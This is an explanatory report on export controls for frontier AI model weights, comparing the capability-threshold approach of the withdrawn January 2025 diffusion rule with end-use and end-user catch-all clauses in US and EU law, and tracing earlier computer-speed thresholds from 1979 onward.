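# Export controls on frontier AI model weights and end-use catch-all rules

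## What an export control on an AI model controls

An export control requires people to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to civilian items with military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and fast computers. In January 2025 the United States extended its controls to the weights of the most advanced artificial intelligence models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule. It deleted the rule from the regulations in November 2026.

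American export law also contains an older method, which restricts exports according to who will use an item and for what, even if the item is ordinary. Any group of states that wants common export rules for AI would have to choose between these methods or combine them. Understanding that choice requires some idea of what a model consists of and what a licence does.

### Weights and hosted access

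An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants, and the finished numbers are called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, according to a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet.

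Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which the developer still has. The recipient does need software and enough chips to run the model, so a very large model is of little use to someone with a laptop. But running or modifying a model takes far less computing power than creating one. People who hold the weights can "fine-tune" the model by training it a little further on new data. NTIA gave the benign example of adapting a model to a language that its original training left out, and the worrying one of removing its safeguards and passing on the result.

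Most commercial users never receive the file containing the model's weights. They use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider, and customers send text to the model and receive text back. This arrangement, called hosted access, is as good as having the file for many purposes.

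A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account, but it loses that control once somebody else has the weights. NTIA pointed to the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system built so that no single party can shut it down. Very large models are a partial exception, because they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands.

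Hosted access still leaves small gaps in control. Users can sometimes bypass a hosted model's safeguards, and some developers sell fine-tuning through the API. In principle, an attacker could also extract the weights through a badly built interface. The January 2025 rule, whose text is preserved in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, addressed extraction in its security conditions for overseas data centres. Operators had to cap the rate of data flow through every interface that touched controlled weights, and further restrict any interface through which all the weights could be extracted in six months or less. For a one-terabyte model, extraction in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

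US export law already distinguished between using an item and receiving the knowledge behind it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Export* tells researchers that a foreign colleague in the United States may operate a controlled instrument without a licence, but may need one to receive the technology or source code. The January 2025 rule made a similar distinction for AI, since its data centre conditions did not prohibit API access to models. In June 2026, a dispute arose over whether hosted access can itself count as an export.

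### How a licensing system works

Most American export controls on civilian items are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Act allows Commerce to keep a control list, require licences for the items on it and investigate violations.

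Each entry on the list has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The January 2025 entry for model weights was ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for "technology", the regulations' term for technical information. Software entries have a D instead of an E.

Before checking the list, an exporter has to determine whether the EAR cover the item at all. They do not cover "published" material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the regulation, technology or software is generally excluded once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, staff guidance from a physics laboratory at Stanford, counts posting on an open website as publication. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are therefore excluded. A little oddly, a company might need a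 licence to send a powerful weight file to one foreign laboratory but not to post the same file online for anyone to download. The exclusion suits material that explains things, such as textbooks and conference papers, better than it suits weight files, which can do the work for people who don't understand it.

Foreign direct product rules also extend US controls to items made abroad with American technology or equipment. Under the rule BIS wrote for weights in January 2025, a model trained outside the United States came under the EAR if the data centre ran on controlled chips and the model met the technical test in ECCN 4E091. The rule also covered fine-tuned versions. A foreign company could therefore need American permission to send its own model to a third country.

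The next matter is whether anything has happened that counts as an export, and the word covers more than shipping:

- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. An upload to a foreign server qualifies as much as a crate on a ship.
- A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, a definition that the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already contained. A *transfer (in-country)* is a change of user or use inside one foreign country.
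- A *deemed export* happens without anything crossing a border. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

Deemed exports matter a good deal to AI companies because they employ engineers from all over the world. BIS recognised this, and its January 2025 rule, as reproduced in AGORA, exempted releases of weights to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or in one of 18 foreign destinations, mostly close allies. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer, for example, could still access the weights.

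An item covered by the EAR can be exported lawfully in several ways, according to the Linux Foundation's guide for open-source programmers. The regulations may require no licence for that item and destination. A licence exception may apply, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. Otherwise, the exporter has to apply for a licence and wait for approval.

The regulations often state in advance whether officials should lean towards approving or denying a licence application. A *presumption of approval* means the exporter can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse, while a *presumption of denial* means the exporter has to show why officials should grant one. The January 2025 rule applied a presumption of approval to applications to send advanced chips to the 18 favoured destinations, and a presumption of denial to applications to send controlled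 weights to users based anywhere else. A worldwide licence requirement can therefore be close to a formality for one destination and close to a ban for another, even for the same item.

### The two triggers

One type of export control, the *capability-keyed control*, requires a licence based on a technical measure of the item. ECCN 4E091, for example, covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The licence requirement applied to every destination. The recipient's identity mattered only when the exporter looked for an exception or an official reviewed the application.

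A technical measure is convenient because the exporter can check it before there is any customer. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it has used, without having to investigate anybody. The drawback is that the government mainly worries about what the model can do in the wrong hands, and computing power can become a poor guide to that.

A control can instead depend on the expected end use (what the recipient will do with the item) or end user (who the recipient is). A *catch-all clause* does this by requiring a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or has been warned that it is headed for a missile programme, for example. The exporter's burden then shifts to finding out about customers, and the law has to specify how much an exporter must know before the licence requirement applies.

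Some end-user rules require less investigation. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a chip licence requirement has applied since November 2023 to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, and to their subsidiaries in other countries. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. It is much easier to find out where a company is headquartered than what it intends to do, although its headquarters are only a rough guide to its intentions.

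Real rules combine these triggers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a control that BIS introduced in November 2026. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips when they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a stated amount of computing power to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau. The rule combines a list of items, a knowledge test, a numerical threshold and a class of end users. BIS then added an end-use test by exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

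### One file, two recipients

Suppose an American developer holds the weights of a closed-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A hospital in India wants a copy of the weights so that it can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. Months later, an Indian military laboratory asks for the same weights.

If the January 2025 rule had ever been applied, both transfers would have needed a licence, because the model was over the threshold. Both would have faced a presumption of denial, because India was not among the 18 favoured destinations. The hospital could still have argued its case, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might have agreed. The official text of the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists access to healthcare among the benefits of advanced models and weapons development among the dangers. But the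 threshold did not distinguish between these uses, so whoever reviewed the application would have had to do so.

If both recipients had been in France, the rule's exception would have covered them both, provided that they stored the file in a facility that met the security conditions. The hospital might have struggled to meet those conditions, which included a windowless server room and either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

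If the model were trained with only 10^25 operations, the threshold would not require a licence for either recipient, in India or in France. The smaller model may still be good enough for the laboratory, especially after fine-tuning on the laboratory's own data.

A catch-all clause treats these cases differently. It might require a licence for any item that the exporter knows will help to design weapons. The hospital would then get its file without a licence, whatever the size of the model. The laboratory, if it works on weapons, would need a licence for both the large model and the small one. This is clearly the better result if buyers are honest about how they will use the model.

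The laboratory can hide its identity by ordering through a front company with a medical-sounding name. A developer that did not know who the real user was, and saw no warning signs, has not broken the clause. Alternatively, the hospital can receive the file in good faith and later give the laboratory a copy. This is an in-country transfer and may need its own licence, but somebody has to notice it first. That is harder than noticing the diversion of a machine tool, which an inspector can find missing from the factory floor, because the hospital still has the weights after giving away a copy.

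This problem affects a licensed copy of the large model just as much, since the compute threshold doesn't help track a file after export. The threshold does give the government a chance to refuse before the first copy is exported, which is probably the best argument for tying the license requirement to the item. The drawback is that the hospital has to apply for a license.

### Timeline

- **January 2025.** BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which created ECCN 4E091. It took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.
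- **May 2025.** On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, as an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The text nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, so for a year and a half the United States had a weight control on its books that nobody enforced.
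- **June 2026.** The Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences for two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- **November 2026.** On 19 November BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule, ECCN 4E091 included. It did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same document that introduced the new end-use control on data centres.

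## End-use and end-user catch-all clauses, 1990 to 2024

An export control list covers only the items on it. In the 1970s American officials began to worry that common goods that needed no licence could help a foreign government build weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department official Brian Nilsson (2000), in *"Catch All" Controls*, dated the first American response to the early 1980s, when the government introduced a catch-all control for nuclear end uses. It later expanded its controls in response to Iraq's weapons programmes.

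### Iraq and the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative

Before and during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States discovered that Iraq had been making chemical and biological weapons and missiles with what Nilsson called "low-level dual-use items". Dual-use items are civilian goods, software or knowledge that also have military uses. The discovery came just as the government was removing many items from control at the end of the Cold War. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By 2000, according to Nilsson, more than 95 per cent of American exports were items that the EAR covered but did not list.

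Besides the gaps in the list, the licensing decisions themselves were a problem. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group affiliated with the University of Wisconsin's law school, examined 771 licences, worth $1.5 billion in all, that Commerce approved for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. The buyers included organisations that American intelligence officials knew were working on nuclear weapons and missiles. Commerce approved some of the sales without consulting the Defense, State or Energy Departments, although federal rules required it to. The exporters had applied for licences in these cases, so a catch-all clause, which only sends more applications to the same officials, would not have helped.

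In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI). The initiative put 50 chemicals under worldwide control and extended the existing nuclear catch-all, so that exporters would also need licences for items that might help develop missiles, chemical weapons or biological weapons. It also introduced penalties for Americans who knowingly helped spread missile technology or chemical weapons.

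In the same statement, the White House said that the President had approved several exports of high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, with safeguards to keep them in civilian use. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq*, the Brazilian machine was going to an aircraft company that had helped Iraq develop long-range missiles. The government could evidently know a good deal about an end user and still approve the sale.

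The regulations followed in March 1991. The White House (1991) said they applied to exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that they are assisting a foreign weapons programme. American catch-all clauses still apply when the exporter either has the relevant knowledge or is given it by the government.

### The clauses in Part 744

The clauses are in Part 744 of the EAR. The table below summarises five of them as they stood in March 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the text in *Control Policy* (2024).

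| Section | End use or end user | Where it applies | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear facilities without international safeguards, and sensitive fuel plants such as those for enrichment | Everywhere except a list of exempt countries | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, or of any range if they are to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Countries of missile concern for the range test; almost everywhere for the delivery test | Any item subject to the EAR |
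| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.21 | Military end uses and end users | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia | Any item for Belarus and Russia; only items on a special list for the other five |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | Any item subject to the EAR |

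Under the weapons clauses, an exporter needs a licence if it knows, at the time of export, that the item will be used in one of the listed activities. For missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, officials then decide case by case whether the item would make a "material contribution" to the weapon, and deny the licence if it would. They consider the specific end use, the importing country's record and any assurances from the buyer.

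The missile clause also requires a licence when a company knows that its product will go into a rocket in a country of missile concern but cannot find out the rocket's range. This is a sensible way to write a rule for AI too, since a developer may know that a customer works on weapons without knowing which ones.

The military clause, 744.21, is narrower for China than for Russia. An exporter that knows a Russian army unit will use its product needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, but for a Chinese unit it needs one only if the item is on the special list. BIS can close that gap case by case, because the same section lets it inform a company that a licence is required for "any item". BIS also publishes names of military end users, but exporters must still judge for themselves whether an unnamed buyer in the listed countries is military.

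The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added the military-intelligence clause, 744.22. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, applies a presumption of denial. It defines a military-intelligence end use quite narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment in support of a military-intelligence organisation. Translating intercepted messages with a language model would not obviously count. But the exporter also needs a licence whenever the recipient is itself such an organisation, for example Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, whatever the recipient plans to do with the item.

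In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed extending the approach to "military-support end users".

These clauses apply only to items that the EAR cover. Section 744.6 goes further by restricting what "U.S. persons" do. They need a licence to support a foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, or a military-intelligence body in the countries listed for section 744.22. Support includes shipping a foreign-made item between two foreign countries, and "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the programme.

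This matters for AI because providing access to a hosted model looks more like a service than a shipment. The clause may also cover some uses of open-weight models. As worded, it would require an American engineer to get a licence before knowingly fine-tuning a freely downloadable model for a foreign biological weapons programme, even though the EAR do not cover the published weights.

BIS has also used 744.6 to regulate the chip industry. In a public notice written into the section, it informed Americans that sending certain chipmaking equipment to China and other Group D:5 countries could support weapons programmes and so, with some exceptions, requires a licence "regardless of end use or end user". The legal basis is a possible end use, but in practice the requirement depends on the equipment's technical specifications and destination. A catch-all power can therefore end up supporting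 a control based more or less on capability.

### What an exporter has to know

Most of the clauses depend on the word "know", which the EAR define broadly. Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog hosted by New York University, quotes the definition, under which knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. The government can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

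Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies what to do in six steps:

1. **Look for red flags.** These are signs that a buyer may be hiding the real use, user or destination. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and a customer who turns down routine installation and training.
2. **Inquire if there is a red flag.** Without one, the exporter can normally rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it.
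3. **Do not self-blind.** A company may not, for example, instruct its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor.
4. **Get the information to senior staff.** The law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company.
5. **Reconsider the sale after the inquiry.** The company can proceed if it has found a good explanation for the red flag.
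6. **Otherwise, stop.** The company should drop the sale, or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

Suppose a foreign medical company asks a developer for a copy of the developer's model weights, but has no website and won't say which hospitals it serves. The lack of a business background and the vagueness about end use are both red flags, so the developer has to ask questions. If the company replies with contracts from two hospitals and the developer verifies them, the export can go ahead. If the company sends a vague letter instead and the developer exports the weights anyway, BIS could later argue that the developer had knowledge of a forbidden end use. If the company had presented a plausible website and story from the start, the developer would have had no duty to look further.

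The existing list of flags suits physical goods better than model weights. Several items concern packaging, shipping routes, delivery dates and freight companies, which don't help much when the product is a file. The bakery test is also weaker, because general-purpose products fit almost any line of business and a mismatch between product and buyer is harder to spot. A bakery that has no use for industrial lasers might well want a language model, though perhaps not its own copy of the weights.

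BIS can write better flags for a particular technology, as it has for chips. One flag concerns a customer whose website advertised, before October 2022, that it could make advanced chips. Another concerns a chip design with more than 50 billion transistors that will be combined with high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory used in AI hardware. An exporter can use a numerical threshold like this one to decide when to investigate, without every buyer having to apply for a licence.

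In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to clarify the knowledge standard. Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed to ask what a "reasonable person" in the exporter's position would conclude, and to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not". It would have increased the listed red flags from 12 to 23 and offered a safe harbour from enforcement to companies that reported a red flag and how they had resolved it before shipping. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Despite the proposal, the definition has kept the phrase "high probability".

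### Is-informed letters

When the EPCI controls came in, exporters told the government they did not know which buyers it was worried about. Nilsson described the is-informed process as a response to exporters' requests. Under this process, BIS notifies a company that it needs a licence for a specific transaction, or for specified items going to a certain user. Under the weapons clauses, the reason must be an "unacceptable risk" that somebody will use the items in a weapons programme or divert them to one.

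Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give specific notice. The official can give it orally but must follow with a written notice within two working days. Under the general provisions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter whose goods are already in transit must stop the transaction until it obtains a licence. Once notice is given, the exporter's own opinion of the buyer no longer matters. A company cannot treat silence from BIS as approval, because the ordinary knowledge test still applies without a notice.

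BIS can also inform all exporters at once by adding a name to its published Entity List. The list identifies organisations to which exports need special licences because they are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides who goes on it. Exporters can check the list in minutes, and a listed organisation can ask the committee to be taken off.

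The government does not publish is-informed letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing broader public rules. The June 2026 order to Anthropic probably relied on the same power.

Secrecy lets officials act on intelligence they would not want to publish, and they can prepare a letter much faster than a new regulation. But a competitor that has received no letter may keep selling a similar product to the same buyer, and allied governments cannot match a restriction they don't know about.

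### The European version

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) governs dual-use exports from all 27 member states. National authorities issue the licences, which the Regulation calls authorisations. Article 4 contains the main catch-all clause and sets out three levels of awareness:

- **Informed.** The exporter needs a licence if the national authority has told it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for a forbidden use. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) already contained this trigger.
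- **Aware.** An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- **Grounds for suspecting.** A member state may pass a national law that requires a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion.

An American exporter with knowledge of a forbidden use must apply for a licence. Under the EU's "aware" test, the exporter only has to report the use to officials, who then decide whether a licence is needed. That is easier on small companies, which may not know how to judge a weapons risk. However, the Regulation's definitions do not include "aware", so an exporter has less guidance than in the United States on how strong its evidence has to be.

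Article 4 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, parts for illegally exported military items, and military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. "Military end-use" means only building an item into listed military equipment, or using production, test or analytical equipment, or unfinished products, to make or maintain such equipment. Putting a model into a drone's control system would probably qualify. An army's use of the same model for planning or translation would much less clearly qualify. The EU clause has no equivalent of 744.22, which can apply because of who the user is.

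Article 5 adds a clause for cyber-surveillance items, which the Regulation defines as dual-use items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data. The forbidden uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. The same three levels of awareness apply, but here the exporter must notify the authority if it is aware of the use "according to its due diligence findings". The law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* calls this one of the few areas where the EU controls items that the United States does not. A general-purpose language model would probably fall outside Article 5 because it is not specially designed for surveillance, even if a police force used it to read intercepted messages.

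Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, including by adopting its own national list. Article 10 lets other member states use that list. Suppose Spain lists a type of AI model for human rights reasons, and the European Commission publishes the entry. An Italian developer would then need a licence to export such a model if the Italian authorities informed it that the model might be intended for uses of concern. Italy would not need its own list, and the other 25 states would not have to agree.

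The Regulation also makes it harder for a buyer refused in one state to obtain the same item from another. Under Article 16, a national authority that denies a licence notifies the others. Before another state decides on an essentially identical transaction, it must consult the state that refused, which normally has 10 working days to reply. The second state can still grant the licence, but it must explain its decision to the other states and the Commission. Article 4 extends this arrangement to unlisted items.

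### Other governments adopt the idea

In 1991 the White House said that multilateral export controls are the most effective and that it was seeking allied support in the existing supplier groups. In these informal groups, exporting states agree on common lists and guidelines. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, added a catch-all clause to its guidelines in 2002. The Missile Technology Control Regime did so in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

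Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items, reached a narrower agreement in December 2003. They undertook to require a licence for unlisted items going to a country under an arms embargo when the government has informed the exporter that the items may have a military end use. An exporter that itself knows of a military end use must notify the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence.

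UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, applies to every state. The European Union's Regulation summarises it as requiring states to establish domestic controls to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including "appropriate controls" over related materials, equipment and technology. This requirement leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Under the US nuclear clause, officials reviewing a licence consider whether the recipient's country has sufficient export controls of its own, which gives the resolution some practical effect.

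Governments are still changing their catch-all clauses. In October 2025, Japan widened its catch-all control for conventional weapons so that its trade ministry can require a licence when it suspects diversion, even for exports to Japan's closest partners. The EU held a meeting on catch-all controls with partner countries in October 2024.

### Evidence on how the clauses perform

It is hard to say how well catch-all clauses work. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024. They issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 denials, or about one for every 38 licences. The denied exports were worth €0.2 billion. Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144.

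These totals combine listed and unlisted items, so they don't measure how often a catch-all clause changed the outcome. Either better enforcement or worse compliance would also produce the rise in infringements.

According to the 2004 American proposal, BIS searched its database and found 149 businesses that had applied for licences in 2003 because of what they knew about an end use or end user. BIS also reported 21 criminal convictions and 34 administrative settlements in the 2003 fiscal year, but these cover all types of export violation.

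The small number of applicants, 149, could mean either that the clause worked or that few companies paid attention to it. BIS's explanation was that a company with reason to suspect a weapons use will either apply for a licence or give up the sale. Abandoned sales do not appear in licensing statistics. This explanation is plausible, especially for large companies, which have much more to lose from a prosecution than from one missed order.

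There is better evidence that European states apply the clauses unevenly. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 of the 27 member states that have adopted the "grounds for suspecting" test for weapons and military uses under Article 4, including Belgium, which has done so only in Flanders and Wallonia. Ten have adopted the corresponding test for cyber-surveillance, including Belgium for the same two regions. Germany, France and the Netherlands have adopted neither. An exporter with grounds for suspicion therefore needs a licence in Milan, but in Lyon it needs one only once it becomes "aware" or the French authorities inform it.

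EU member states received 320 licence applications for cyber-surveillance exports in 2024, issued 293 authorisations and denied 13. Most of the applications concerned telecommunications interception systems. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that use of the new catch-all control itself "has been limited to date". This may be partly because the Commission did not publish guidelines for exporters until October 2024, more than three years after the EU adopted the Regulation.

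Exporters' main complaint has been that the duties are vague. Nilsson conceded that "reason to believe" made the controls challenging for exporters, and that the controls had at times burdened both government and industry. Published names and is-informed letters reduce the uncertainty, but only for buyers the government already knows about. In 2004 BIS argued that the exact wording of the standard makes little difference to a business deciding whether to make a sale. That may be true when the evidence is strong, but a developer with a slightly odd customer still has to guess how officials will later view the case.

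The clauses also depend heavily on exporters, who are usually paid only if the sale goes ahead. The ban on self-blinding applies to companies that choose not to know how their products will be used, but it does much less to stop a buyer who lies convincingly.

Checks after delivery are supposed to catch some of these buyers. In a post-shipment verification, BIS officials check what the recipient has done with the item. If they cannot complete the check, for instance because the buyer has disappeared or the host government won't cooperate, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List. The buyer then has to promise cooperation and state the end use of future purchases. These checks work reasonably well for a machine but much less well for weights, because a buyer can give someone else a copy and still have the weights when the inspector arrives.

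The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report for Congress, argued that export controls make weapons programmes more difficult and expensive, which gives other measures more time to work. Defenders of controls do not claim that they stop every determined buyer. The argument for delay is persuasive for a nuclear programme, which needs many different items over many years, so each delay can set it back. It is weaker for model weights, because a buyer who obtains one complete copy does not need a second shipment. A catch-all clause could still slow that buyer by restricting the chips, technical help and later models it needs.

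## Capability thresholds for computers, encryption and AI training, 1979 to 2024

A technical limit spares exporters most of this guesswork about buyers. The United States and its allies controlled computers by speed during and after the Cold War, and encryption by key length in the 1990s. They had to keep relaxing both limits, for reasons that are also relevant to a limit on AI training.

### Computers before 1991

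Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as under earlier versions of the law, sellers needed Commerce Department approval for nearly every computer sale to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The United States coordinated these controls with its allies through CoCom, a committee in Paris that tried to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet bloc.

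Officials rated a computer by its processing data rate, roughly the number of bits it could handle per second. A trade article from January 1985, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, describes an informal limit of 48 million, above which CoCom members effectively could not sell mainframes to the Soviet bloc. Defense Department officials called this limit the red line. Commerce officials denied that it existed but agreed that machines above 48 million got closer scrutiny.

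The measure could rate a much stronger computer below a weaker one. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, compared two machines under an earlier version of the rules for China. The stronger machine had sixteen processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and with its own memory. The rules rated such processors separately, so the machine stayed under a limit of 100 million. The weaker machine had only two of the same processors, but they shared a memory. The rules therefore counted one processor in full and the other at 75 per cent, which put the machine over the limit at 154 million.

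Personal computers made broad controls impractical because manufacturers worldwide were selling millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. It kept its controls on supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese companies made. Under a 1984 arrangement, the two governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. Some buyers had to accept safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance or audits of the computer's use.

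### MTOPS and the country tiers

In 1990 CoCom adopted composite theoretical performance, a measure expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined the peak speeds of a computer's processors and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one. Exporters could calculate the result from hardware specifications without running any software, but it was only a rough guide to how fast the computer would do a real task.

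In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was building workstations above that threshold, and one of its employees challenged President Clinton about it when he visited the company. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), as BIS was then called, raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS. American officials had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected.

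An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which was not part of the main panel's findings, called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured indexing them to progress in computing. The US government instead kept setting new fixed thresholds.

In January 1996 it also divided the world into four tiers, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes:

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence at any speed.
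- **Tier 2**, which included countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users and from 2,000 for military or weapons users.
- **Tier 4**, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, faced an almost complete ban.

The tier 3 rule combined a performance threshold with an end-user test. For computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to decide whether a buyer in China or Russia was really civilian. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and companies took over much of the screening that officials had done. But seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006),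 in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, describe a Sun Microsystems machine that turned up at a Chinese military research institute after one of Sun's Hong Kong distributors allegedly sold it without a licence.

In late 1997 Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Defense, State and Energy Departments could each force a licence application by objecting within ten days. The President also had to justify any further increase in the limit to Congress, which did little to slow the increases:

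| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in about six years. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular type of server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 MTOPS. GAO complained that officials based the increases on what computers were available and had not clearly explained which security interests they were protecting at each level.

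### When a speed limit can hold

Commerce and Defense had commissioned *Building on the Basics* to help set the 1996 limits. Goodman and colleagues argued that controlling computers by speed makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need powerful computers, and people cannot solve them properly without such machines.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on these problems.
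3. Powerful computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

The study used these premises to derive a range of possible limits. The bottom of the range is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically control or that countries of concern already have, whichever is faster. Whether governments can control a computer depends on factors such as its size, how many units the manufacturer has sold, how many dealers sell it and whether the owner can upgrade it without help. The study assumed that control lasts about two years after a product goes on sale. The top of the range is set by the least demanding military application that needs a computer faster than the bottom allows, and if no such application exists, no limit is worth setting.

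For mid-1995, they put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One cluster of military applications began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. A limit of 5,000 to 7,000 therefore looked reasonable. But they expected the bottom of the range to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

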